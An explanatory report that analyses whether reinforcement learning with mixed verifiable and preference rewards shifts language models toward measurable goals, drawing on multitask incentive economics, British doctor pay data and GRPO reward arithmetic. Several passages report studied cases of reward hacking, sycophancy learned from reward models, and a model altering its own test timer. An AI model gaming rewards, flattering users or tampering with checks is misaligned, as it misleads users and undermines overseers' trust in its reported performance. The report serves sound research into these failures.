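# Does training drift toward the measurable objective when only some rewards can be verified?

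## Two kinds of reward and the problem of the proxy

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in making a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and its developers now train it on its own output. They give it a prompt, let it write one or more responses, score each response with a number (the reward), and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses. How strongly a step reinforces a response depends on the advantage, which is how much better that response scored than the comparison responses. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the comparison responses are other responses to the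 same prompt.

This procedure works the same way wherever the reward comes from. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write its two main varieties as essentially the same formula, except that one uses a model that predicts human preferences and the other uses a function that checks the answer. So developers can easily train a single model on both kinds of reward, but the effect on the model is much less obvious. The checkable part of the reward might come to dominate what the model learns, at the expense of everything that rests on judgement.

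### Three ways to score a response

A verifiable reward is a training score from a check with a definite answer. For a competition mathematics problem with a known answer, the model is prompted to put its final answer in a box, and a short program compares it with the answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the model's program against a set of tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also count checks of citations against retrieved documents. Their definition requires that a machine can do the checking without a model of human preference.

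Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. For these, developers collect pairs of responses, record which one people preferred, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its output is the preference reward. The reward model reads the prompt and the whole response but, as Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward*, never sees a reference answer. The preferences don't always come directly from people. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers had one of their earlier models judge each pair four times, in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs on which the averaged verdict was clear enough. The resulting helpfulness score predicted which answer that earlier model would prefer.

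The third kind of score comes from a checklist. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer, and a judging model decides which of them a response meets. The rubric reward is the weighted share: the weights of the criteria met, divided by the weights of all the criteria. Suppose someone with sudden chest pain asks what to do, and the rubric has four items, weighted as in that paper:

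- tells the person to call an ambulance (essential, 1.0)
- names other warning signs, such as breathlessness (important, 0.7)
- explains possible causes (optional, 0.3)
- avoids advising the person to wait and see (pitfall, 0.9)

A response that does everything except name the warning signs scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76.

Rubric rewards belong with preference rewards on the subjective side, because a language model has to judge whether a response meets the criteria. Even the items on a medical checklist, which look like matters of fact, require this judgment, for example when the model decides whether a paragraph "explains possible causes". Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. This is true of the formula, but it can make rubric rewards seem more objective than they are.

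Commercial developers already use joint training, which is reinforcement learning of one model on both verifiable and subjective rewards, in the same run or in successive stages. The last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps, with rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. The developers added the preference reward only for the final 400 steps because they had found that training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

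By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had replaced its conventional reward models with rubric-guided judging for tasks that are hard to verify, and had dropped the mixed stage. It now trains separate specialists and then teaches one model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. According to the report, this largely avoids the loss of performance "often encountered" in mixed reinforcement learning. That remark is a reason to look for crowding out, but it isn't evidence of it, because it doesn't specify whether the abilities that suffer are the checkable ones.

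### Surrogates and true endpoints

All of these scores are proxies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training with rubrics optimises the policy to pass the checklist as a particular judge applies it, which is different from achieving the quality that the checklist approximates. Similarly, a correct boxed answer is a proxy for a sound solution.

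In medicine, a surrogate endpoint (S) is a measurement used in place of the true endpoint (T), the outcome that matters in itself. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), who call T the target outcome, describe an example in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. A clinical trial measured the change in patients' daytime blood pressure after two months as a surrogate for the outcomes the investigators cared about, which were strokes, heart disease, heart failure and deaths.

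Investigators use surrogates because they make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Estimates of the share of trials that rely on a surrogate for their main result range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition. But surrogates leave the real benefit uncertain, and harms have little chance to show up in a small, short trial.

A surrogate has to predict the effect of a *treatment* on the true endpoint. If blood pressure is the surrogate for stroke, lowering it with the drug has to prevent strokes, and it isn't enough that patients with lower blood pressure have fewer of them. Statisticians have argued over how to establish this since Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria in 1989.

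The terms carry over to training as follows.

| In a clinical trial | In training a language model | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change in training | Developers replace half of the chat prompts with mathematics problems |
| Surrogate endpoint (S) | The automatic score | The reward model's score for a letter of condolence |
| True endpoint (T) | Quality as a careful reader would judge it | A careful reader's opinion of the letter |

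The analogy is imperfect. In a drug trial, blood pressure only measures the drug's effect, whereas a training reward also drives the change it measures. Researchers also seldom observe T directly. Yin and colleagues used a large language model to judge open-ended responses, while Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models, which they treat as a stronger reference and not as the truth. So an experiment usually compares an easily obtained surrogate with a better one.

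### What "crowding out" could mean

People who worry that measurable rewards crowd out the rest can have at least three different things in mind, and each needs different evidence.

Absolute loss means that subjective quality falls. Showing it requires comparing responses from before and after training under the same judge. The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 allow this comparison for its first, reasoning-oriented stage of reinforcement learning. The score fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a judging model compares answers to difficult user requests, but rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark. The developers took this to mean that the stage had limited influence on what users prefer, which seems fair. Still, the results show that the answer to even the simplest version of the question can depend on the choice of benchmark.

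Slower gain means that quality rises by less than it could have. A before-and-after comparison cannot reveal this, because quality still rises. Detecting it requires a second run with the same budget and a different reward. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. The untrained model won 4.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The copy trained on mathematics with a verifier won 29.9%, while the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 61.2%.

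If developers replace half of the chat prompts with mathematics, conversation may improve less because the model practised it less or because the mathematics interfered. Developers can tell these explanations apart with another run on only the remaining chat prompts. If conversation does as well in the mixed run as in this one, the smaller improvement came only from reduced practice.

Divergence means that the score for a quality rises while the quality itself falls. Showing it requires measuring the same policy repeatedly during training, with both the training score and an independent measure. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with a policy trained on medical rubrics under a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The training score rose more or less to the end of the run. On HealthBench, a separate set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy peaked at step 200 and had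 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. It still finished above its starting point, so measuring only at the start and end would have shown an improvement and missed the decline.

Divergence also differs from the other two because it doesn't require a second reward. A policy trained only on a preference score can diverge from what readers want. So divergence in a mixed run is not enough to conclude that the verifiable reward contributed to it.

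### Verifiable, easy and precise are different things

Discussions of "the measurable objective" often treat three properties as one. A task is verifiable if a definite check settles the score, easy to score highly on if a little training brings a lot of reward, and precisely measured if the score closely tracks the quality that matters. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It divides verifiability into five parts: agreement on what a good solution is, speed of checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by how good they are. A task may have only some of these.

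Verifiable tasks can be hard to score well on. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with a verifier raised the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, from 7.7% to 14.3%, while training with the reward model raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 61.2%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but it would be odd to call the exam the easy target.

An exact check doesn't guarantee a precise measurement either. A right answer reached by bad reasoning earns full marks, while a well-reasoned answer in the wrong format earns none. Such misformatted answers made up 1.8% of the untrained model's answers on one mathematics benchmark. One verifier that Yin and colleagues used gives 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 when it can extract no final answer, so an honest "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong guess. Tu and colleagues report that models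 often refuse to answer far less frequently after training on verifiable rewards. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81, though R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that a checkable answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. Its main claim is that training is robust to erroneous rewards. If that holds widely, precision would matter less than one might expect.

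Checklists have the opposite problem, because a score such as 0.76 looks more exact than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with the majority verdict of their panel and found that it wrongly credited responses in 10.3% of judgements on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones. A stronger judge, using the same checklists on the same responses, did so about 5% of the time. Preference rewards can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Gunjal and colleagues cite a tendency of reward models to base their scores on response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

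The three properties lead to different predictions. If training drifts toward whatever is verifiable, it should favor mathematics. If it drifts toward whatever score is easiest to raise, and the reward model overrates long, warm letters, it could favor those letters at the expense of mathematics. DeepSeek held the preference reward back until the last 400 steps as a precaution against problems with the reward model.

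### An early statement of the worry

The best-known version of this concern in writing about AI is older than most of these training methods. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that trial and error works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. You can find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying things and seeing what works, but you can't find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano gives other examples, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with their lives versus helping them live well.

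People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies. At first, people will notice when a proxy goes wrong and fix it. Eventually the fixes will become too complicated for people to work out unaided, and will themselves depend on trial and error against some measure. A police force could then lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and make the public feel safer by hiding its failures. In the terms above, slower gain will have become divergence.

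Christiano says that none of these concerns is novel, and he offers the essay as a picture of how things might go. It reports no experiment. It also describes a whole society over years, while this report concerns a single model over some hundreds of steps, though he thinks the basic problem would be much the same inside an AI laboratory if progress were fast enough. His argument doesn't require any model to acquire the measurable objective as its goal. In a later comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he calls himself fairly agnostic about whether AI systems will optimise the objectives used to train them. He argues there that selection favours easily measured goals because they are easier to pursue. The people and organisations that pursue them therefore tend to outcompete the others, and to concentrate on the easily measured parts of their own goals.

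## Why effort moves to the tasks that are measured

Economists made a version of this argument about human employees long before anyone trained a language model on rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing. In the paper's model, the critics are right if doing more of one task makes the other harder for the teacher.

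### The multitask model

An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks but can't see how much effort goes into each. The employer sees only noisy measures of some tasks, such as test scores, which depend on both teaching and luck. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The worker decides how to divide effort among the tasks, given the pay and how burdensome the work is.

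Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will do some work for a fixed wage. Without this assumption, nobody would do an unmeasured task, so rewarding the measured tasks couldn't draw effort away from it.

Suppose a teacher has two tasks, test preparation (measured) and open discussion (unmeasured). The teacher adds hours to each until the cost of one more hour equals what that hour earns. An extra hour of discussion earns nothing, so the teacher stops when another hour would no longer be agreeable. Now the school raises the bonus for test results, and the teacher does more test preparation. If the tasks compete, this makes the next hour of discussion more burdensome, and the teacher cuts discussion until its cost is back at zero. For each extra hour of test preparation, discussion shrinks by

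k = C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here C₁₂ is how much an extra hour of test preparation raises the cost of the next hour of discussion, and C₂₂ is how much an extra hour of discussion raises that same cost.

In an invented example, let t₁ be the weekly hours of test preparation and t₂ the hours of discussion. Suppose the teacher's dislike of one more hour is t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 for test preparation and t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 for discussion, so that k is ½. With no bonus, the teacher spends 4 hours on each. With a bonus worth 3 per hour of test preparation, the teacher spends 8 hours on it and 2 on discussion. The bonus raises total work from 8 hours to 10 but halves the time spent on discussion.

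The pupils in this example do learn more basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who turned out in 1989 to have given pupils the answers to a state test. In that case the score rises without the learning, which is divergence. The multitask model does not depend on cheating, and it explains absolute loss and slower gain rather than divergence.

### Weak pay and separate jobs

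What should the employer do about it? If only the first task has a measure, the best pay rate for it is

α = (B₁ − k·B₂) / (1 + ρσ²s)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on each task, σ² is the noise in the measure, ρ is the worker's dislike of risk, and s is how much the pay rate has to rise to get another hour of work. The denominator was familiar from models with a single task. When the measure is noisy and the worker is cautious, tying pay strongly to the measure is expensive because the worker wants compensation for the risk. The second task enters through the numerator, which is the value of an hour of test preparation minus the value of the discussion it displaces.

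If the test is exact (σ² = 0), k is ½, and the two tasks are equally valuable, the right bonus is half of what test preparation is worth. With the same k, the formula gives a negative bonus if discussion is worth more than twice as much as test preparation. So measuring a task exactly is not enough to justify rewarding it at full strength.

Noise in measuring a task affects the teacher's effort through pay. It makes the employer reluctant to pay much for a badly measured task, and the low pay leads the teacher to spend less time on it. At given pay rates, noise doesn't change how the teacher divides the hours. If the same holds in training, a noisy reward model draws less effort than an exact check only when its score ends up with less weight.

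In the extreme case, the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is split between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation, where a client can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

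They cite fast food as an example. Companies such as McDonald's took at most 10% of sales from franchisees, who kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. On their account, franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because they also own the restaurant's long-run value and so have a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentives would let it run down. This explanation was made after the fact, and others are possible.

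The employer can also split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the employer should give two identical workers different jobs. One gets the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives and a heavier load, and the other gets the rest, with weaker incentives. The strong incentives then can't draw effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure, because a different worker does those. DeepSeek's practice of training separate specialists before teaching one model to match them all looks similar, though the final model still has to do every job. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Likewise, a correct answer and a clear explanation of it are parts of the same response.

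For work that can't be split, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) proposes choosing a different agent. A company that can measure its profit well but its environmental impact poorly should hire a chief executive who cares more about the environment than the company does, then tie that executive's pay strongly to profit. The nearest equivalent in training would be to start from a policy with unusually strong habits of good writing and then reward correct answers.

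Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, suggest keeping the agent uncertain about which task will earn more. This works on people who dislike risk, because they balance their effort across the tasks as insurance. The approach seems less promising for a training algorithm that maximises average reward, because the algorithm would treat random weights on the tasks more or less as their average.

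### When one task helps the other

All of this reverses if the tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier. For example, pupils who read fluently may be easier to lead in a discussion. In that case k is negative, and a bonus for the measured task raises effort on both.

If the invented costs are instead t₁ − ½t₂ − 2 for test preparation and t₂ − ½t₁ − 2 for discussion, the teacher again starts with 4 hours of each. The same bonus of 3 again raises test preparation to 8 hours, but discussion now rises to 6. If the test is exact and the two tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is one and a half times the value of test preparation, because the bonus also increases discussion.

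Whether tasks are substitutes or complements depends on whether working on one makes the other harder or easier for the agent. An employer may value two tasks much more in combination, as a reader values an answer that is both correct and clear, but this doesn't make either task easier to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that most of their results, including those on fixed wages and job design, come from a version of the model that assumes all tasks are substitutes.

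### What happened when Britain paid its family doctors for quality

In 2004 Britain began linking up to 25% of family doctors' income to published quality targets through the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme left out many useful activities. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to study 42 activities, 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded. It divided them into measurement (such as recording blood pressure) and prescribing. For each activity, the study projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and compared that projection with what doctors did in the first and third years of the scheme.

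| Activities | Year 1, against trend (percentage points) | Year 3, against trend (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The small first-year differences for unrewarded care could be chance, but the third-year shortfalls are statistically significant. Unrewarded care continued to improve, but more slowly than its earlier trend, and unrewarded measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 46.0% just before the scheme was announced to 78.4% in its third year, when the earlier trend pointed to 91.4%. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a large success because it would have ignored that trend.

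Within the rewarded activities, too, the largest first-year gains were mostly in an easy task, recording whether patients smoked. For stroke patients, the recording rate was 37.7 points above trend. Recording smoking status was technically simple, few practices had been doing it consistently, and the practices did it themselves.

It is unclear how much of the shortfall the payments caused, because the scheme started everywhere at once and left no practices without it for comparison. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, but that trend pointed to 91.4% and may have been about to flatten anyway. The timing also fits the multitask model poorly. Rewarded activity jumped in the first year, so unrewarded care should have suffered most then, but it stayed on trend until later. By that point most practices had already reached the level that earned full payment on most targets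 and had no financial reason to do more.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For care that was never rewarded, it reported a median change of 0.0 points after one year and −1.9 after three. These figures come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so they don't independently confirm Doran's finding. The review does add evidence about rewarded activities. Across all those with usable data, the median gain over trend was 6.1 points after one year and only 0.7 after three. When the government later withdrew payments for some activities, recorded quality fell 12.8 points below expectation within three years.

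Ho and colleagues also found signs that some tasks are complements. Some studies reported "halo effects", in which paying for an activity in one group of patients, such as advice on giving up smoking, was associated with more of it in groups for which the practice was not paid. But patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care, so a single scheme can evidently include both complements and substitutes.

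### From pay to reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared designers of reward functions to people who draft contracts, since both must put what they want into terms that inevitably leave something out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the comparison by applying the multitask model itself to AI.

In their version, a response has several qualities, and the evaluation scores only some of them. The model has a fixed budget of effort to divide among them, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. Let w be how much a quality really matters to the developer and r how much the evaluation rewards it. The policy behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

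- λr + (1−λ)w for a scored quality
- (1−λ)w for an unscored quality

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to what the model has already absorbed of the developer's aims. Those absorbed aims correspond to the teacher's willingness to hold some discussions without a bonus. Wang and Huang don't assume that the model literally calculates anything, only that its behaviour fits such weights.

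Take two qualities that matter equally (w = 1), one scored with r = 1 and one unscored, and let each quality be the square root of the effort it receives. With λ = 0.5 the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The policy gains most when an extra bit of effort brings the same weighted improvement in both:

1 / (2√e₁) = 0.5 / (2√e₂)

So the unscored effort, e₂, is a quarter of the scored effort, e₁. With a budget of 1, the scored task gets 0.8 and the unscored task gets 0.2, instead of the ideal 0.5 each. Scored quality rises from 0.71 to 0.89 and unscored quality falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Total quality falls only from 1.41 to 1.34, so a developer who looked at the total might not notice much.

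Training can also make a model more capable, which here means increasing its budget. Suppose the policy starts with a budget of 0.5, split evenly so that both qualities are 0.5, and training then increases the budget and introduces the biased weights at the same time.

| | Budget | Effort on the unscored quality | Unscored quality | Unscored quality with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
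| After modest growth | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| After larger growth | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The writing gets worse than it was before if the budget grows but stays below 1.25, and improves above that, though by much less than it could have. The bias is the same in both cases, so an improvement in a model's writing since training began is only weak evidence about whether the reward is pulling effort away from writing.

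Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, unscored qualities never get more effort than they would ideally, and that the overall result is worse than it could be. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any evaluation of limited scope. That conclusion is too strong. They argue that a reward model that outputs a single number covers only one dimension of quality. But the developer's objective in their paper, the weighted sum of all the qualities, is also a single number, and a policy trained on exactly that number would divide its effort ideally. The effort each quality gets depends on how strongly the score responds to it. A reward model that reads the whole response can respond to many qualities at once, but it may weight them wrongly.

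The paper's example of sycophancy fits this reading. Human raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, so the reward model overrates pleasing answers and the policy learns to flatter. In this case a subjective quality, pleasing the user, crowds out accuracy.

To predict such effects, Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight. They say that a scored quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. This is wrong even in the simple example above, where the scored quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets 0.8 of the effort instead of 0.5. If r falls to 0.9, the index falls to 0.95, but the quality still gets 0.78. Because the qualities share one budget, whether one gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

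*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index based on how well a set of tests covers each quality. If no test covers honesty, the library reports the maximum distortion for honesty. The results are useful as a list of gaps in the tests, but they can't confirm the theory because the calculation assumes it. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

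*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, uses the term "reward hacking" broadly. It separates neglect of unmeasured qualities from active exploitation, such as tampering with the program that runs the tests, and advises against combining them into one rate. A model that writes correct code with poor comments is neglecting an unmeasured quality, while a model that alters the timer on its own test is engaging in exploitation.

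### If the objective leaves something out for good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how bad neglect can become if optimisation continues. In its model, a system improves the world according to an objective that includes only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them up.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes may add up to no more than 100. If the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four attributes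 reach 5, and the total rises to 20. The system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1. The objective rises throughout, but the total value ends up lower than it started.

They prove that if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the conditions under which the total can fall below any given level. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must become either impossible or not worth the resources, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to get extremely bad.

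These results describe the limit, but training runs stop before reaching it. It also isn't clear how a letter of condolence could become unboundedly bad. The rise before the fall probably does carry over, and it means that an incomplete objective can look good for quite a while.

The paper's two remedies are to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed or to revise the objective along the way. If diversity and well-being can't change, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Revision works if people always choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, if the system doesn't waste resources, and if it doesn't change things faster than people can respond. Both remedies require people to know the state of what they left out, which is hard when no good measure of it exists.

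### Do the premises hold in training?

Wang and Huang add the fixed budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom need only a rising cost of effort, and their worker can work longer. Wang and Huang justify the budget by noting that a model always has finite computation when it answers. This is plausible within a single response. If an answer has to be short, words used to check a proof can't be used to explain it to a beginner.

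Even there, the budget may not be fixed. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models someone delegating a task to an agent that answers with a language model. The agent chooses how many tokens to use, at a constant cost per token. If training penalizes length only slightly, a policy can learn to write a longer answer that contains both the proof and the explanation.

The argument is much weaker across separate prompts, because a long proof in one response doesn't reduce the words available for a letter in another. Mathematics can crowd out letters only if the two share something over the whole training run. They share training steps, but developers decide how to divide those, and giving more to mathematics only means less practice at letters. They also share the model's parameters, so an update that improves proofs changes the same numbers that produce letters. That change could make letters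 better or worse, or have no effect on them.

Another candidate for the effort budget is the distance that the policy may move from where it started. Developers often penalise this distance, which they measure with the KL divergence, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to responses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recounts experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, beyond a certain distance, quality fell while the training score kept rising. This is evidence that the score can diverge from quality, but it doesn't show that changing the policy on mathematics leaves less room to change it on letters, because a policy can change a great deal on one kind of prompt and very little on another. None of these works measures an effort budget in a model during training.

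Whether skills are substitutes is the more important question, because the main prediction reverses if they are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares the interactions among qualities of an AI system's output to those among tasks in the economists' models, where effort on one task can make effort on another harder or easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell effectively assume substitutes, since every attribute in their model draws on the same limited resources.

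Wang and Huang allow that an unscored quality may "free-ride" on effort that goes to a scored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They maintain that some under-investment remains unless the two go together perfectly, but their own set-up allows a counterexample. Suppose that, with the earlier budget of 1, half of the effort on the scored quality also counts toward the unscored one. The policy then puts all its effort into the scored quality, and the unscored quality is 0.71 instead of 0.45. The reward causes no distortion in this case, because no other split would give a better total.

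Half is a high estimate, and nobody has established the equivalent figure for mathematics and letters. But the run described earlier, in which a small model trained only on mathematics became much better at conversation, suggests that the spillover is sometimes large.

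## How a training run combines two rewards

When a developer gives two rewards the same weight, one can still have several times the influence of the other on training, because the training algorithm rescales the scores before using them. This is a result of the rescaling arithmetic, so it can happen even when the two skills being rewarded don't compete.

The calculation for combining two rewards depends on whether both score the same response. In some runs they do. For example, when a user asks for the solution to a mathematics problem, explained for a beginner, a verifier checks the final answer and a judging model scores the explanation. In other runs, each prompt has only one kind of reward, and the algorithm combines their effects by averaging its updates over a batch that contains both mathematics problems and requests for letters. DeepSeek-R1's last stage mostly kept the rewards on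 separate prompts.

### Two scores for one response

Developers usually combine rewards on one response by adding them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of GRPO and its extensions, gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined verifiable rewards with learned reward models and added a length-based reward with its own weight. GRPO then computes each response's advantage from its total reward, r, within the group of responses to the same prompt:

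A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Subtracting the mean score for a prompt shows how each response compares with the others for that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, so that a prompt with scores from 0 to 100 doesn't outweigh one with scores from 0 to 1. If the result, called the advantage, is negative, training makes the response less likely.

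Here are four invented responses to the beginner's question. The last column belongs to an alternative method discussed below.

| Response | Verifier (answer) | Judge (explanation) | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.10 | −1.00 |
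| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.88 | 0.41 |

GRPO makes the response with the best explanation, D, less likely and the one with the worst, A, more likely. Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight, but within the group the verifier's scores differ by a whole point (standard deviation 0.5) and the judge's by at most 0.2 (standard deviation 0.07). D would get a positive advantage only if the developer gave the judge more than five times the verifier's weight.

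*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If they are correlated, it also depends on their covariances. In the example, the advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with the verifier's scores and −0.62 with the judge's.

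The judge's reward can also dominate. If the judge scored the same explanations out of 100, as 50, 60, 60 and 70, the advantages would be −1.41, 0.07, −0.07 and 1.41, and whether an answer was correct would barely affect them. Many reward models output numbers with no fixed range, so which reward dominates can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The balance also changes from prompt to prompt. If all four answers are correct, the verifier's scores cancel and only the judge's scores affect the ranking. So a plain sum of a pass-or-fail check and a judge's score with a narrow range ranks answers roughly by correctness and uses the explanation to break ties. For a mathematics question, that may be what the developer wants. As the policy improves and more groups become uniformly correct, the judge's scores gain influence even if the reward weights stay the same.

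When rewards are simply added together, noise increases a reward's spread and therefore its influence. This is the opposite of the economists' model, in which a noisy measure led the employer to pay less for the task. Ichihara and colleagues show the effect with a toy problem in which a small network chooses among 50 options and receives three rewards. All three are built on the same hidden value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards.

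They also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead of Japanese. A judging model preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Sarashina, a Japanese model, also lost accuracy but won 66% of its comparisons, so a lower score on one reward didn't always make the translation worse overall.

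### Normalising each reward first

The obvious fix is to compute a separate advantage for each reward and add them. In the example, the verifier's scores become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the judge's become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The last column of the table shows their sums. Both rewards now have a correlation of 0.38 with the summed advantage.

But when the two rewards have equal influence, training encourages D, which has the wrong answer, and discourages A, which has the right one. That makes sense only if the developer thinks a clearer explanation is worth as much as a correct answer. Few people would think so for a mathematics question, though they might for a summary.

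Normalisation has a second drawback. If the judge had scored the four explanations 0.595, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.605, the normalised scores and the advantages would be exactly the same as before. A gap of 0.01, which might vanish if the judge scored the explanations again, would be enough to reverse the treatment of A and D.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem by writing each score as true quality plus noise. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by is then roughly

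√(variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When the responses are about equally good, nearly all of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by that spread inflates the noise to the size of a real difference. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with a reward model on 10,000 chat prompts, removing the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative writing part of ArenaHard. Removing the division made little difference with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards, because those scores contain almost no noise.

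Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied a related problem in models trained to act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied among responses to the same prompt, and measured the gradient, or parameter change, from each part of the training objective. The gradient from the task grew with the variance, while the gradient from general penalties, such as the one for moving away from the original model, stayed the same. Where the rewards barely varied, the task gradient was mostly noise and the penalties dominated the update. The model then drifted toward stock reasoning that looked varied but had little to do with the prompt.

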